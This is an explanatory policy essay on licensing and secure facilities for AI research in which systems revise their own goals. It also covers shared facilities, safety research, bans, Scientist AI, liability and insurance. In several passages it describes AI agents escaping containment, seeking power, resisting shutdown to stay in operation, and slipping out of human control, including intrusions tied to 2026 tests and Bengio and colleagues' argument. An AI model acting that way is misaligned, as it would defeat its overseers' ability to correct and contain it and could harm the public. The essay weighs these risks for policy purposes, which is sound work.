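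The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* uses a model to estimate that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million. That estimate would be relevant if the rules delayed a whole data centre, but the example project uses 12 chips, which could do other work while the company waited. The company would mainly lose time.

### Universities and small companies

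A rule that requires a $37 million building for a $50,000 experiment could limit the research to a few companies, which also have the most to gain from favourable results. IFP, which supports some new AI rules, warns against a regulatory system that concentrates power in a few companies.

The tiers remove part of this problem, because a university could study weak models without a secure facility. For stronger models, universities could share a site, as biologists do. The Biosecurity Research Institute at Kansas State University charges the university's own researchers $162 to $324 a day for Level 3 laboratory space, according to its *Schedule of Charges*, so 60 days would cost less than $20,000. Such fees are low because someone else has paid for the building. In 2003, the US government gave about $120 million each to two national containment laboratories and $7 million to $21 million each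 to nine regional ones, according to Choi's *Biocontainment labs awarded*.

Pathogen research takes place at many sites despite strict containment rules. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites one count of 3,515 Level 3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. The same review warns that many high-containment laboratories opened without consistent international oversight, and nobody has a complete register of them. AI regulators would have to keep sites from multiplying in this way, because each extra site would hold another copy of a dangerous model.

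Public money also does not guarantee quick access. One of the two national laboratories, in Boston, was finished in 2008 but did not begin Level 4 research until 2018, after years of lawsuits and safety reviews. A university with space in a shared AI facility would still need a company to let it use a high-grade model there, so a law that funded the building would also have to settle access to models.

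### Safety research

Sheth and colleagues want open-ended systems to be audited, but they also want researchers to use them for safety work. An open-ended system can keep inventing new attacks on another AI model, which helps that model's developers find weaknesses, and it might automate research into how models work inside. If every experiment needed its own 118-day review, a team running one at a time could complete only about three a year. The delays would also hurt regulators, who need this research to learn which tests detect a change of goals.

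Reviewers could reduce the delay by approving a series of related experiments at once, under one set of limits. Many searches for weaknesses can also keep a fixed objective and scoring rule, which would put them in a lower tier. Some safety research would become easier, since IFP expects a secure cluster to let developers evaluate dangerous models with less risk of escape.

Exempting safety research from the rules would be a mistake, because an experiment meant to improve safety can still have an unsafe network connection. The tests that led to the 2026 intrusions were partly meant to find out how dangerous the models were.

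### Would the limits destroy the benefits?

Sheth and colleagues describe an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They also report that sceptics think safety limits will either fail or remove what makes open-ended systems useful.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, shows why speed matters. It needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing objects into bins. A computer could test every program against a fixed scoring rule, so nobody had to read them, and the proposed rules would not require anyone to. Two people who together read 96 revisions a day would need more than 28 years to check that many.

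The objection therefore applies mainly to systems that need to change their own aims to make discoveries. The example project would test whether such systems exist. No known experiment has settled this, so nobody can yet say how much value the limits would destroy. Sheth and colleagues reply to the sceptics that finding the risks early could spare the field much harsher rules after an accident.

### Power, secrecy and shared facilities

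IFP warns that automated AI research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else. The company might gain great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. IFP calls these risks speculative. Secure facilities, which are designed to keep information in, could increase these risks by making it harder for the public to notice what a company had achieved.

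Rival governments might be alarmed too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will threaten cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres, against any foreign AI project that could dominate them or escape control. They think this threat can deter reckless projects, but they recommend making data centres more transparent and building them far from cities. A site with 12 chips would be unlikely to provoke a strike, but a closed national centre with many thousands of chips, devoted to AI systems that rewrite their own goals, might look like the kind of project they describe.

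A shared public facility would take control of access away from individual companies, but someone would still have to run it. Nevo proposes that the US government own the most secure sites and operate them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, alongside an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

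*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to restrain a government that took control of all advanced AI development, but takes no position on whether a government should do so. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to block the project from training a new model or expanding a system's permissions. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and an employee who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case.

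These safeguards would suit a shared facility too, but it would also need to be run by a body that does not choose the projects or own the discoveries. Otherwise, a government running the facility could approve its own work, reject its critics' proposals and keep the results.

An international facility would make it harder for one country to do this. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, each member state has one vote on the governing council, and the founding agreement rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. An AI facility could copy the voting system but could not publish everything, because some results would help attackers. Its members would also have to trust one another with the weights of their best models. For now, a national facility that foreign inspectors can visit seems more achievable.

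### Work moving abroad

The example project is small enough that a company could avoid a domestic law by renting 12 chips in another country. To prevent this, the law could cover a company's projects wherever they run, as a condition of doing business in the home country. That condition would not affect a foreign company that never sells there.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that voluntary pauses by industry will not stop governments from racing to build more capable AI. IFP estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If the rules delayed all American AI development by 118 days, they would use up almost half of that lead. But the rules would delay only covered projects, and ordinary training would continue. The loss would be serious if systems that choose their own goals turned out to be the quickest route to better AI, as some researchers in the field expect.

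IFP wants AI policies that do not disadvantage cautious companies and countries, and suggests that the United States and China use their talks on AI risk to agree on guidelines for automated research. Such an agreement would help more than a domestic exemption, although each country would still find it hard to verify what the other was doing.

### False confidence

A company with an official certificate might take risks that it would otherwise avoid. Brundage and colleagues support audits but worry that they could become a "checkbox exercise". IAPS notes that attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

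Suppose a secure facility cuts the chance of a breach per project from 10% to 1%. If companies then run 20 projects instead of the one they would have run without it, the expected number of breaches doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. A regulator could prevent this by limiting how many high-risk projects run at once and publishing every failure of a barrier. Restricting certificates to narrow, checkable claims would also help.

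Companies can be overconfident without any certificate, as Anthropic and its testing partner were about their test environments.

### The case for not doing the research

Other critics think the rules would allow too much. They say nobody should build powerful AI systems that revise their own goals in any facility, however good, until people understand the risks.

The fullest argument comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It concerns AI agents in general:

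1. Nobody knows how to set an agent's goals so that it avoids harmful behaviour. The stated goal may have loopholes, or the agent may learn a different goal that happens to fit its training.
2. Whatever its goal, a capable agent is likely to find that staying in operation and gaining power help to achieve it.
3. People could therefore lose control of such an agent permanently, and nobody can say how likely this is.
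4. When a possible harm is extreme and its probability unknown, researchers should not run experiments that might cause it.

The argument is even stronger for open-ended goal revision, where developers do not try to fix the goal at all.

A simple calculation shows why a good facility might not satisfy these critics. If a project's expected benefit is B and a catastrophe would cost L, the project is worthwhile only if the probability p that it causes one satisfies

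p < B / L

With a benefit of $100 million and a loss of $10 trillion, p would have to be below one in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 300,000 similar projects without a catastrophe. The developer would instead have to rely on an argument about how well the barriers work, and a single fault shared by the barriers could make the resulting estimate of p wrong by a factor of hundreds.

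Some of these critics want a ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Bengio signed it. MIRI, the research institute that commented on the Senate bill, also wants an international halt. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies took a milder position in July 2026. Their letter, which IFP discusses, asked the US government to support developing tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wanted to be able to slow down later, and did not ask for an immediate pause.

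Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of AI, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals in the world. To keep it from developing any, its developers would train it towards an objective that does not depend on the effects of its answers, or ask it only about hypothetical situations.

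In the example project, the company would replace its 200 agents with one such system. Researchers would ask it which theories best fit their data and which experiment would best distinguish between them, then choose and run the experiments themselves. The company might get many of the discoveries it wants, but it would not learn whether agents that choose their own aims make more discoveries. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it provides no evidence of how well a full-scale system would perform.

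Supporters of supervised research have several answers. Hendrycks and colleagues think competition between states would defeat a voluntary pause. IFP argues that slowing AI also does harm, such as delaying medical treatments. It proposes setting risk thresholds in advance and encouraging any company that crosses one to move staff and computing power from the riskiest work to safety research and useful products. Sheth and colleagues do not want broad limits on development. Researchers also cannot learn much about how systems revise their goals without watching some of them do it.

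The argument about competition is weaker against a binding ban than against a voluntary pause. A ban would be hard to enforce against secret projects, but so would a licensing law. The need to learn from experiments is a good reason to study weak models, which can do little damage, but it does not justify starting with the strongest ones.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Bengio and colleagues accept that society may build powerful agents anyway. They suggest using Scientist AI to estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm, and to block the dangerous ones. A temporary ban on only Tier 4 projects would address much of their objection and still let researchers gather evidence in the lower tiers. The ban would stop the example project, at least until experiments with weaker models showed that staff can reliably detect changes in goals.

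### Liability, insurance and voluntary standards

Instead of requiring special facilities, lawmakers could make companies pay for harm, require them to insure against it, or leave them to follow an industry standard. Each would affect the example project differently.

| Approach | Before the run | During the run | After an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The company weighs possible damages against the cost of precautions | Nobody outside can stop it | Victims who can trace the agents may sue |
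| Compulsory insurance | An insurer sets a price and conditions, or refuses cover | The insurer can require monitoring and withdraw cover | The insurer pays up to a limit |
| Voluntary standard | The company may build to the standard | The company can abandon it | Victims gain no new rights |
| Licensing and secure facilities | Reviewers can refuse the project | An inspector can stop it | The company can lose its licence |

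A liability rule like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft lets the company choose its own precautions, and the company usually knows its system best. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose the example project has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. A company worth $2 billion would expect to lose at most $20 million, which is too little to justify even a $37 million facility. A company worth $500 billion would have reason to build one. Liability therefore works poorly for small companies with powerful models, and for any company if the harm is large enough.

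Nevo and IAPS point out that theft raises a similar problem, because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. Nevo adds that spending more on security than its competitors puts a company at a disadvantage.

Brundage and colleagues see insurance as a way to encourage audits. They want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require AI companies that win public contracts to carry explicit cover. An insurer with money at stake would have good reason to inspect the example project, but would struggle to set a price because nobody has a record of losses from this kind of research. In the United States, nuclear plants must carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident through a common fund, but they still need a licence.

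Thiergart and colleagues' task force is the main attempt at a voluntary standard for the highest level of security (SL5). About 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI companies, work on its technical side. The standard would be very useful to a company that wanted to build a good facility, but it cannot make a reluctant company act. Nevo points out that one version of Google DeepMind's policy promised only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI companies on the present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

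A regulator could use all three approaches by requiring licensed companies to carry insurance and meet a security standard. Insurers would then give companies a financial reason to maintain their precautions between inspections, and inspectors would have a detailed standard to check facilities against.
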